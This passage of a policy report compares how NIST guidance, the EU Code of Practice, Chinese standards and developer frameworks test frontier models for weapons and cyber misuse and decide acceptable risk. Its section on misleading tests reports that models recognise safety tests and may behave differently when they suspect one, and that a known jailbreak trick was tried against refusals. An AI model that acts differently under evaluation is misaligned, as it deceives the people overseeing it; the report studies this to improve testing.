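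3. If the results are unclear or worrying, it pays for slower and more precise tests.
4. It hires a red team, people who act as attackers, to try to get past the safeguards.
5. It compares the results with what people have actually done with similar models already on the market.

Simple tests are mainly useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities, since a model that fails at something much easier than the dangerous task probably can't do the dangerous task either. However, NIST acknowledges that the best models often match human experts on the easier biology and chemistry tasks, so frontier developers will rarely be able to stop at simple tests.

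For chemical and biological misuse, Appendix D describes four types of evaluation.

| Type | What testers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Put hundreds or thousands of set questions to the model | Shows knowledge more than usefulness |
| Assistant task | Ask for guidance on a specific job and mark it against a rubric | A good mark may not mean the job would succeed |
| Expert assessment | Let specialists question the model and judge its answers | Depends on the specialists' opinions |
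| Uplift study | Compare people working with and without the model | Slow and expensive |

A developer with little money can also compare its model with one that others have studied. For example, NIST thinks a developer might reasonably conclude that its model's risk is manageable if the model scores much lower on laboratory troubleshooting questions than a model that gave novices real help in a laboratory trial. This comparison doesn't help a developer whose model scores higher than every model already studied.

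NIST recommends that the company compare its red team's expertise, time and money with those of the attacker in the threat profile. If the team falls short, the company can give it more access or split a hard task into pieces. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. It should also find the least access it needs to succeed, from the API to the weights. The level of access matters if the company later publishes the weights, because a red team that fails against the app has shown little about what people could do with a downloaded copy.

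The AI 800-1 draft sets no minimum number of testers, hours or questions. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own plan, but the draft gives little basis for judging that plan inadequate.

### What signatories of the European code must do

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to run light, often automated tests at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training computation, and a full evaluation before the model goes on the market. The full evaluation must use methods that are at least state of the art, give reproducible results, and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Signatories still largely choose their own methods, because the Code lists question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies only as examples. A company could comply without a laboratory trial if it showed that its other methods were state of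 the art for the risk.

The EU Code is stricter about elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Signatories must use techniques that make them less likely to underestimate the model or be deceived by it. They must match what misuse actors could get out of the model, and test it with the kinds of tools that customers are likely to connect to it. NIST gives similar advice, but signatories have promised to follow the Code.

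The Code also covers the expertise, access and engineering support that testers need. Their expertise might be a doctorate, a recognised evaluation method they have designed, or three years' work in the field. They need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough engineering support to notice when a software bug or a refusal by the model has lowered a score.

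The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. Some methods take longer, such as the laboratory trial with 153 novices, which took eight weeks, or about 40 business days.

In its report to the AI Office, the company must explain how it elicited the model's capabilities and how the scores compare with human baselines, where these exist. It must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and officials can ask for more. Five samples are unlikely to reveal a rare failure, but they let a reader judge whether the test was serious.

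### Outside evaluators and two exceptions

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, proper information security, and no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A plain reading of "no financial dependence" would exclude a small testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer, though this is not clear.

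One exception covers a "similarly safe or safer" model. The signatory compares its new model with a reference model whose risks are already acceptable, and has to satisfy three conditions:

- it foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant light benchmarks, within a negligible margin;
- it knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

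A smaller, cheaper version of an existing product is the obvious candidate for an exemption from outside testing under the EU Code of Practice. A model can serve as the reference for comparison if it was on the market before the Code's Safety and Security chapter came out in July 2025, even if no outsider ever tested it. The Code also lets a signatory disregard minor capability gains that don't materially raise the risk. In principle, a company could release a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and avoid outside testing for some time. An auditor should therefore ask when an outsider last tested any model in the chain.

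The other exception applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators could easily be hard to find for weapons risks, since NIST notes that information about some of these risks may be closely guarded.

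After release, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow their disclosure rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

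### China's question banks

For its Chinese filing, a company measures its service against GB/T 45654-2025, translated into English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard kept the pass marks of its predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The 2024 text requires a company that does its own assessment to get signatures from its legal representative and from the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment.

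The company first writes three banks of questions, which it must update at least once a month. It then draws random samples from each.

| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 100 |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% | 15 |
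| Model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The standard is fairly strict in one respect. It defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, so a company can't pass simply by adding a filter that catches bad answers afterwards. The last test in the table penalises excessive caution, but its questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, customs and gender, so it would not catch a model that refused to help a chemistry student.

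The 31 risks do not include weapons or malicious software. The nearest entries are the promotion of terrorism or extremism, danger to national security, and a catch-all for other content that the law prohibits. The standard also does not set a separate pass mark for each risk, so good answers on one subject can make up for bad ones on another.

How many weapons-related failures could a model have and still pass? The arithmetic depends on the questions the company writes.

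- If it writes no weapons questions, the model could help with weapons every time and the test would not show it.
- Suppose the company treats weapons as part of the terrorism entry and devotes to them all 50 questions that the standard requires for that entry. A sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would contain about 25 of them. Even if all 50 came up and the model failed every one, it would score 95%, provided it answered everything else acceptably.
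- With more weapons questions in the bank, the model could fail up to 100 in the sample and still pass.

The refusal test is only slightly stricter. The standard requires at least 20 questions for the terrorism entry. With that minimum, a sample of 300 from a bank of 500 would contain about 12 of them. A model that wrongly answered all of these but correctly refused every other question would stay within the limit of 15 failures in roughly 95% of random draws.

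These figures show what the standard allows but don't measure how Chinese models behave. The provincial office may well ask harder questions of its own. Companies that have to meet the standard helped write it. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu are among the drafting organisations of the 2025 version, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) is among those of the 2024 text. Industry involvement is normal in standard-setting, but it makes an outside check more valuable.

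### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the testing themselves, and public bodies add to it. The main US body is CAISI (now CAISSI), which can test a model with public weights without the developer's agreement. Its mandate includes assessing "adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition, and it has published several evaluations of Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work. It tests models on narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

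The EU's AI Office and China's cyberspace offices have legal powers to test models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of existing universities and laboratories, not a single government testing centre.

Some of the most detailed public evidence about dangerous abilities in Chinese models comes from the American and British governments. CAISI, the US government center that tests AI models, has a stake in the results because it tracks competition with China. But it describes its methods, and anyone can rerun its public benchmarks on a downloaded model. Its private benchmarks are harder to check.

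### Results for American and Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. It found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was only a modest improvement on the DeepSeek model.

CAISI puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale with a statistical method taken from school examinations, which estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves. A 400-point gap means the odds of solving a task differ by a factor of ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points lower would solve it about 9% of the time, and one 200 points lower about 24%.

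CAISI also measures these gaps in months, by comparing Chinese models with earlier American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Two months later Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2, which resembled an American model from six months earlier in overall ability, but one from only four months earlier in cyber ability.

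CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results on two cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in part of a widely used web browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. CTF-Archive contains 285 practice puzzles from a security training site.

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score | CTF-Archive puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% | 65.6% |
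| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | – | 32% (estimated) |

GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench was well under half of Mythos Preview's, so a model that lags by a few months can still be much less useful to an attacker. The American models also rank differently on the two benchmarks, which is a reason not to rely on a single test.

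A stronger Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, followed within weeks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests the two bodies ran before Moonshot had published the model's weights. One test, which UK AISI had also used for Mythos Preview, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
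|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the simulated network | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The strongest American models finished the attack about twice as often as Mythos Preview had in April, so American models improved quickly too. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts shows that it can finish the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

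Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Comparable evidence on weapons is much scarcer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, against a human average of 22.6%, according to a Chinese translation of a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. Neither result concerns chemical or nuclear weapons. NIST advises developers to think carefully before publishing detailed risk estimates, so the public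 record probably understates how much testing has taken place.

### Signs that a test is misleading

Weak elicitation, or failing to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, makes the model look safer than it is. One sign is a score that changes when testers slightly alter the set-up. CAISI's maths scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. In joint American and British pilot studies cited by NIST, models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they had software tools.

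In another example from the two tables above, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment. The agencies give no reason for the change. The difference is small compared with the gaps between models, but larger than CAISI's published margin of error of 0.9 points.

Safeguards can also lower capability scores. CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters switched off, but it did not remove the refusals trained into every model. Attackers who modify a downloaded model might therefore find it more capable than CAISI did.

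Scores can also be too high, especially when a model has seen the questions in training. GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on a public set of software problems (81.0% to 75.3%) and by about 36 points on a private benchmark that CAISI built (78.0% to 41.7%). Part of the difference may come from the kind of work each benchmark tests, but a developer should be wary of a model that does much better on public questions than on private ones.

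Models can also recognise when they are being tested, which is another problem. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the laboratory Neo Research found this ability in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional.

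A model that suspects it is being tested for misuse might refuse a request that it would grant to a real customer. Testers can look for signs of this suspicion in the model's written reasoning, or compare its answers to realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same request. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so the absence of such signs is weak evidence that it didn't. A bank of standard questions like the Chinese one is presumably among the easier tests to recognise.

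The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The warning is reasonable, but the report argues for an American alternative to these models, and test awareness is a problem in both Chinese and American models.

Proxy tasks, the safe substitutes that testers use for harmful ones, can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. NIST recommends that a proxy be at least as easy as the real harm, so that failing it is evidence that the model could not cause that harm. The simulated network meets this condition because it has no active defenders, imposes no penalty for setting off alarms, and includes a route built for the attacker. Success on it therefore overstates what a model could do against a well-defended company. CAISI's biology test scores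 how willing and detailed the answers are, not whether they are correct, so a model that gave detailed but wrong answers could look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones.

Refusal tests can be especially misleading. In CAISI's tests on 30 openly malicious requests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the time, even when testers used a publicly known trick to get past its safeguards. But it refused none of the 10 tasks that required it to develop a working attack step by step without any stated bad intent. A test with only openly malicious requests would have made the model look fairly safe.

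## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

After testing, the company uses its scores, red-team reports and perhaps an estimate of uplift to decide whether the risk that remains after its safeguards, which NIST calls residual risk, is low enough to release the model. A signatory of the European code writes its limit down in advance and promises to keep to it. NIST leaves each organisation to apply its own risk tolerance. TC260 ranks risks on a five-level scale but has so far not tied any level to a rule about release.

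### Five expected deaths a year

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the company estimates that the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people is 0.10% without its model and 0.15% with the model and its safeguards in place. Multiplying each chance by 10,000 gives 10 expected deaths a year without the model and 15 with it, so the model adds five.

Five deaths a year is an average. In almost every year nobody would die, but over a decade the model would add about a 0.5% chance of a disaster that killed 10,000 people. The estimate is also uncertain. Suppose the company's experts put the increase in the yearly chance of such a disaster anywhere between 0.02 and 0.20 percentage points, or between 2 and 20 expected deaths a year.

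| | Code of Practice | AI 800-1 | Chinese draft grading standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The signatory, in a framework the AI Office sees | The organisation | Nobody; TC260 defines levels only |
| Main measure | What the model can do | Likelihood and impact for each threat profile | Probability and severity for each application |
| Safety margin | Required | Optional | None described |
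| If the risk is too high | No release until it is acceptable | Consider modifying or delaying release | No stated consequence |

### Limits that signatories write in advance

Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must set measurable tiers of model capability for weapons misuse and for cyber offence. As a hypothetical example, a model might reach a biological misuse tier if novices using it completed a stand-in laboratory task twice as often as novices without it. For risks the Code doesn't specify, a signatory may use another criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

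The company must set at least one tier higher than any its model has reached. Its framework must outline the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. If a model passes the top tier, the company must write a new one. It could set the new tier far above the model's current level, although it would have to justify the choice.

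Reaching a tier doesn't by itself block a release, because strong safeguards may make up for a dangerous capability. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and all the risks together, are acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, since the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have underestimated it, and users may get around the safeguards. Underestimation is a danger with a tier like the invented one, since even the 153-person laboratory trial could easily have missed a true doubling.

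In the example, the margin might lead the company to use the top of its experts' range, 20 expected deaths a year. If its limit were ten, the model would pass on the best estimate but fail with the margin. The Code calls only for an "appropriate" margin, so a second company with the same evidence and limit could choose a smaller one and release its model.

A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, it must take the necessary steps, which may include holding the model back, restricting access, withdrawing it or recalling it. Because the rule covers use as well as sale, it also applies to models a company keeps for its own staff.

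The company also has to justify its decision to the AI Office and list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. In the example, one condition might be that somebody publishes a reliable way to bypass the model's refusals. An auditor should examine this list closely, because it commits the company in advance to what would make it reconsider.

Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can do so in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, so the figure of five deaths may be lost. A model that added 50 expected deaths a year could get the same description as one that added five. Verbal scores also make it hard to judge the overall risk, since there is no obvious way to add an unlikely but severe biological risk to a moderate cyber one.

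The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under METR's sample policy, which is based on the Code, outside assessment "may inform" that decision. Signatories must disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision, but they don't have to let outsiders influence it.

### The organisation's own tolerance

The company could produce its estimate of five deaths by following AI 800-1 fairly closely. NIST asks developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of harm for each threat profile, in numbers where possible, and to compare the result with what attackers can already do. The company then weighs the risk against its "organizational risk tolerances", which may reflect its legal duties. Where the law sets no limit, the company decides its own tolerance.

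NIST expects this tolerance to change over time, for example when the expected benefits increase. The company could argue that its model speeds up vaccine research, saves far more than five lives a year and therefore justifies a higher tolerance. The Code's rules on acceptance have no step for adjusting the tolerance to reflect benefits. A rule that consistently ignored benefits would stop a great deal of useful technology. But a company that estimates the benefits of its own model also earns revenue from them, so it has a reason to overestimate them.

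NIST makes the safety margin optional in AI 800-1 but suggests considering a larger one when a risk is more severe or less certain, and the risk in the example is both. If the company can't manage the risk adequately, it should decide whether to modify or delay the release, perhaps by starting with fewer users or taking more time to measure the risk. NIST's firmest advice on stopping is about theft. A developer that relies on keeping a model confidential should adjust or halt the model's development when it learns that the risk of unauthorised access has grown, until it has that risk under control.

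NIST also wants developers to record how earlier predictions compared with what similar models did. This is a good check on forecasts of common cybercrime, where there are thousands of incidents to count, but it is nearly useless for the hypothetical attack. Ten years without such an attack would be 99.0% likely without the model and 98.5% likely with it, so seeing none in a decade would give almost no evidence about which estimate was right.

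### China's five levels

In Framework 2.0, TC260 proposed grading AI risks by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. Its five levels, in SESEC's translation, are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 1.0 had contained only the concept of grading AI systems. The scheme does not directly account for the company's five deaths, because neither the probability of an attack nor the number of people it would kill is one of the three factors. A popular chatbot with strong reasoning would presumably get a high grade, and a small internal tool a low one.

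Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 intended it as a starting point for sector regulators. The official announcement, as translated by Geopolitechs, described the committee as still "exploring" grading methods. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard.

It released the draft on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing (2026), a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, the grade now depends on the probability of a risk and the severity of its impact. The company's estimate would therefore affect the grade, as a very low probability combined with an extreme impact. The draft still includes scenario and intelligence, along with the type of task, but uses them to identify which risks an application has. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information,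 the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The strictest result decides the overall grade, so good results elsewhere can't offset a dangerous one. That is an improvement on the filing test, in which good answers on politics can make up for bad ones on weapons.

However, the draft grades applications, and one model can power hundreds of them. The company's chatbot, a customer's tutoring service and a hospital tool would each get a separate grade. Grading applications works well for risks that depend on where people use the model, such as faulty medical advice, but it works badly for misuse because an attacker can pick whichever application gives the most help. Someone who built a private tool from downloaded weights would also be unlikely to submit it for grading.

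The consultation's end date is unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives 13 September 2027, as does China Briefing, which notes that the consultation is unusually long. The year may be a mistake for 2026, since 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after the draft's release. In the public record, the standard is still a draft.

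The final text will probably be a recommended standard. According to China Briefing, the authorities could later attach heavier filing, assessment or licensing duties to the higher levels, and it advises companies to design their products around a target level. For now, no stated rule bars the release of an application at the top level. TC260 has sought drafters for sector documents only on finance, healthcare and broadcasting, so there is no sign yet of specific guidance for services that help with chemistry or laboratory biology.

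### How American states define a catastrophe

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed causes, such as expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.

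The hypothetical attack would kill 10,000 people, which is far above that line. But the legislature did not say whether an extra 0.05 percentage points a year makes the risk "material", and it left developers to define the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

The California test also depends on the size of a single incident. Suppose another model made it easier to carry out attacks that kill 40 people each, causing one extra attack every eight years. It too would add five expected deaths a year, but it would fall outside the definition as long as few others were seriously hurt. There are good reasons to worry more about one very large disaster, which can overwhelm hospitals and is harder to recover from, but a company that used the definition as its measure of acceptable risk would overlook the smaller attacks entirely.

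New York came closer to setting a rule on what risk is acceptable. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Courts are used to deciding what is reasonable, so they could have developed a limit case by case. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's text. Illinois's law is also based on the developer's own framework.

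### The thresholds developers have chosen

Several American developers have written capability thresholds, which are the natural models for the Code's tiers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) calls them Critical Capability Levels, meaning levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures. The equivalent documents are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The table gives the lowest misuse thresholds in the versions these companies published in the first half of 2025.

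| Developer | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them | No formal threshold |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets |
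| Google DeepMind | Significantly helps a poorly resourced actor, and so substantially raises their ability to cause mass casualties | Cuts the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less |

Anthropic and Google have issued newer versions since, so an auditor should check which one applied when a particular model came out.

None of the companies expresses its thresholds in expected deaths. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability. Deciding whether the invented model "significantly" or "meaningfully" helps an attacker would therefore require judgement. Its effect on the chance of an attack could be described as a relative increase of 50%, which sounds significant, or an absolute increase of one in 2,000, which does not.

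OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids the rising baseline that complicates uplift trials. But it increasingly departs from marginal risk as NIST uses the term, because attackers now have much better tools than they had in 2021, whether or not OpenAI releases another model.

Google's cyber threshold is the easiest to put into numbers. By the simple arithmetic in NIST's cyber appendix, cutting an attacker's cost per attack to a tenth would allow ten times as many attacks for the same money. A model that cut the cost only to a fifth would allow five times as many attacks and still fall short of the threshold. Google would probably act earlier, since its framework provides for early-warning tests, but the example shows that a model can add substantial harm without reaching the threshold.

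Crossing one of these thresholds triggers safeguards and doesn't normally stop a release. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards for its weapons threshold to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. In practice, this adds a safety margin. The company still had to judge whether the risk was low enough with the safeguards in place, which can't be determined from a capability threshold.

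### Who should set the limit

The case for regulators begins with the fact that the company earns the revenue from a release, while the people an attack would kill are mostly strangers to it. Firms often have similar conflicts of interest, and lawsuits and bad publicity usually keep them in check, but these work poorly for very rare disasters. On the invented figures, the company could release its model and have a 99.5% chance of getting through the next decade without the extra disaster, so its managers would probably never learn whether they had been careful or lucky.

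The developers' record somewhat supports this case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against a list of good practices, and the median score was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part closest to setting limits. Some commitments had also weakened over time without clear justification.

Competition makes it harder for a developer to keep strict limits when its rivals don't. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. One can fault the company for loosening its promises, but its reasoning supports a common rule, since a developer that holds back a risky model loses customers to a rival and the public may be no safer.

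Using marginal risk makes the decision harder when several developers have similar models. If ten companies released interchangeable models, the first might raise the yearly chance of an attack by 0.05 percentage points and the other nine by almost nothing. Each of the nine could truthfully report that its release made little difference, and even the first could argue that a rival was about to release a similar model. Only a body that looks at the whole market can set a limit on their combined risk.

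Those who would let developers set the limit reply that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk a regulator would be limiting. The same scoring study supports them. A framework combining the best practices found at any company would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, compared with 75% on governance. The study suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while frontier risk analysis may depend on methods that are still in development. A regulator would also lack a finished method for analyzing these risks.

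A legal limit on a quantity that experts can estimate only to within a factor of ten would invite manipulation. If the law allowed four expected deaths a year, a company could revise a few assumptions and report 3.9. Regulators have so far preferred numbers that are easy to check and hard to fake, such as the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or the share of acceptable answers in the Chinese filing test, although these are only loosely related to the danger.

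Developers also know their models better than officials do, and they can change a threshold within weeks when a test turns out to be misleading, much faster than a legislature could. This is a strong argument against writing capability tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a public limit on risk. Knowing how a model works is little help in deciding whether the public should accept five expected deaths a year.

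Other industries have separated the two questions. Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people should be considered intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, and it mostly leaves site operators to show how they stay below that limit. The invented model would fail this test because it adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a far larger disaster. But the agency's guide for individuals treats a one in a million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable. The model would pass that test, since five deaths a year among 70 million people is a risk of about one in 14 million for each person. These figures can't be applied directly to misuse, because the agency wrote them for industrial accidents and attackers adapt to the defences they find. Still, the model's opposite results on the two tests show that a regulator would have to choose what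 kind of harm to limit before choosing a number.

It would be sensible for public authorities to set the tolerable level of harm, at first as a broad range, and for developers to propose capability tiers that keep harm within that range. Whether this would improve decisions depends mainly on how much estimates like the one in the example improve. If they stay uncertain by a factor of ten, companies and officials will spend most of their time arguing about them, and a rule requiring certain safeguards above a certain capability would be easier to enforce.

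The EU could also establish a limit on acceptable risk without new legislation. The AI Office receives each signatory's risk tiers, safety margins and reasons for proceeding, and the Commission can restrict or recall a model. If the Commission rejected a company's justification on weapons or cyber misuse and published its reasons, other developers would have their first official indication of how much risk is unacceptable.

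## Reading Chinese developers' own commitments

TC260 has not said how much misuse risk is too much, so Chinese developers could set their own limits, as several American companies have. Their choices matter outside China too, because at least seven of them make highly capable models and release them with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security. Most of the large Chinese developers have signed safety pledges, and a state-backed laboratory has proposed explicit danger lines. But as far as the public record shows, none of the main commercial developers had published thresholds for catastrophic misuse by early December 2026.

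### The industry alliance's promises

The best-known Chinese pledge is the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance is a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whose think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), drafted the pledge. The first 17 signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's cloud business, but not Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

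Signatories promise to set up a safety team, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be open about what their models can do, and research frontier safety. The testing promise is the most relevant to misuse. Signatories commit to having red-teaming experts rigorously test models before each release or update, but for large models the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as "industry, education, healthcare, finance, and law". A tester who followed these priorities closely would check for bad medical advice but might never check whether the model helps someone make a pathogen.

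The text does not mention weapons or the use of models for cyberattacks. Two of the six promises, on data and infrastructure, mostly protect the AI system itself. The nearest thing to a limit is a promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines". Each company chooses its own baselines, and the text sets no consequence for a model that fails to meet them.

The alliance followed up in July 2025, when 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of what they had done, according to CAICT's AI safety governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The examples included team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. There would have been 108 if every company had described one practice for each promise. CAICT suggests that outside testing could verify such disclosures in future, which implies that nobody does this systematically yet. By January 2026 the number of signatories had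 risen to 22.

The same CAICT report shows that a "baseline" can mean a set of compliance points. Its example of a company setting red lines is Alibaba, whose compliance points cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risk criteria, its example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. CAICT thanks Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for their help with the report, so it had good access to Chinese companies and would presumably have used a Chinese example of such criteria if a suitable one had been public.

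Two later pledges extended the first. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT led the release of a "China AI Safety Commitment Framework", which put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. Its absence may not amount to a withdrawal, since the framework can also be read as the alliance's plan for later work. In February 2026, 13 companies signed a further set of promises on the safety of AI agents, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

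### The Seoul signatories and their missing frameworks

Companies promised much more on misuse in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, the kind of document in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their capability thresholds. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others. The British government's updated list of February 2025 had more Chinese companies, including MiniMax (MLex, 2025).

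| | Alliance commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | "Realistic safety risk baselines", undefined | Each company defines when a severe risk is intolerable |
| If safeguards fall short | No stated consequence | In extreme cases, do not develop or deploy the model |
| What to publish | Safety measures, and the model's abilities and limits | A framework covering risk assessment and when not to deploy |
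| Open-source models | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific line |

Singer finds the two texts strikingly similar and thinks the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one. The main thing missing from the Chinese version is the red lines. He suggests that Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines could have looked too restrictive.

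The Seoul signatories were supposed to share their frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. In October 2025, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies worldwide had frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, so a lack of examples to copy can't explain the delay.

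### Shanghai's yellow and red lines

The most explicit Chinese limits come from a research institute, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, along with the results of testing Chinese and foreign models against it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion.

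For each area, the laboratory considers where a model will be deployed, where the threat comes from, and which model capabilities would make the harm possible. This is close to NIST's threat profiles. Skill at planning chemical synthesis, for example, would be less worrying in a tool that only a company's own chemists can use than in a public chatbot. The laboratory then compares the model with a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable risk.

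| Zone | What it means | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable risk | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Early warning | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Intolerable risk | Suspension of development, deployment or both |

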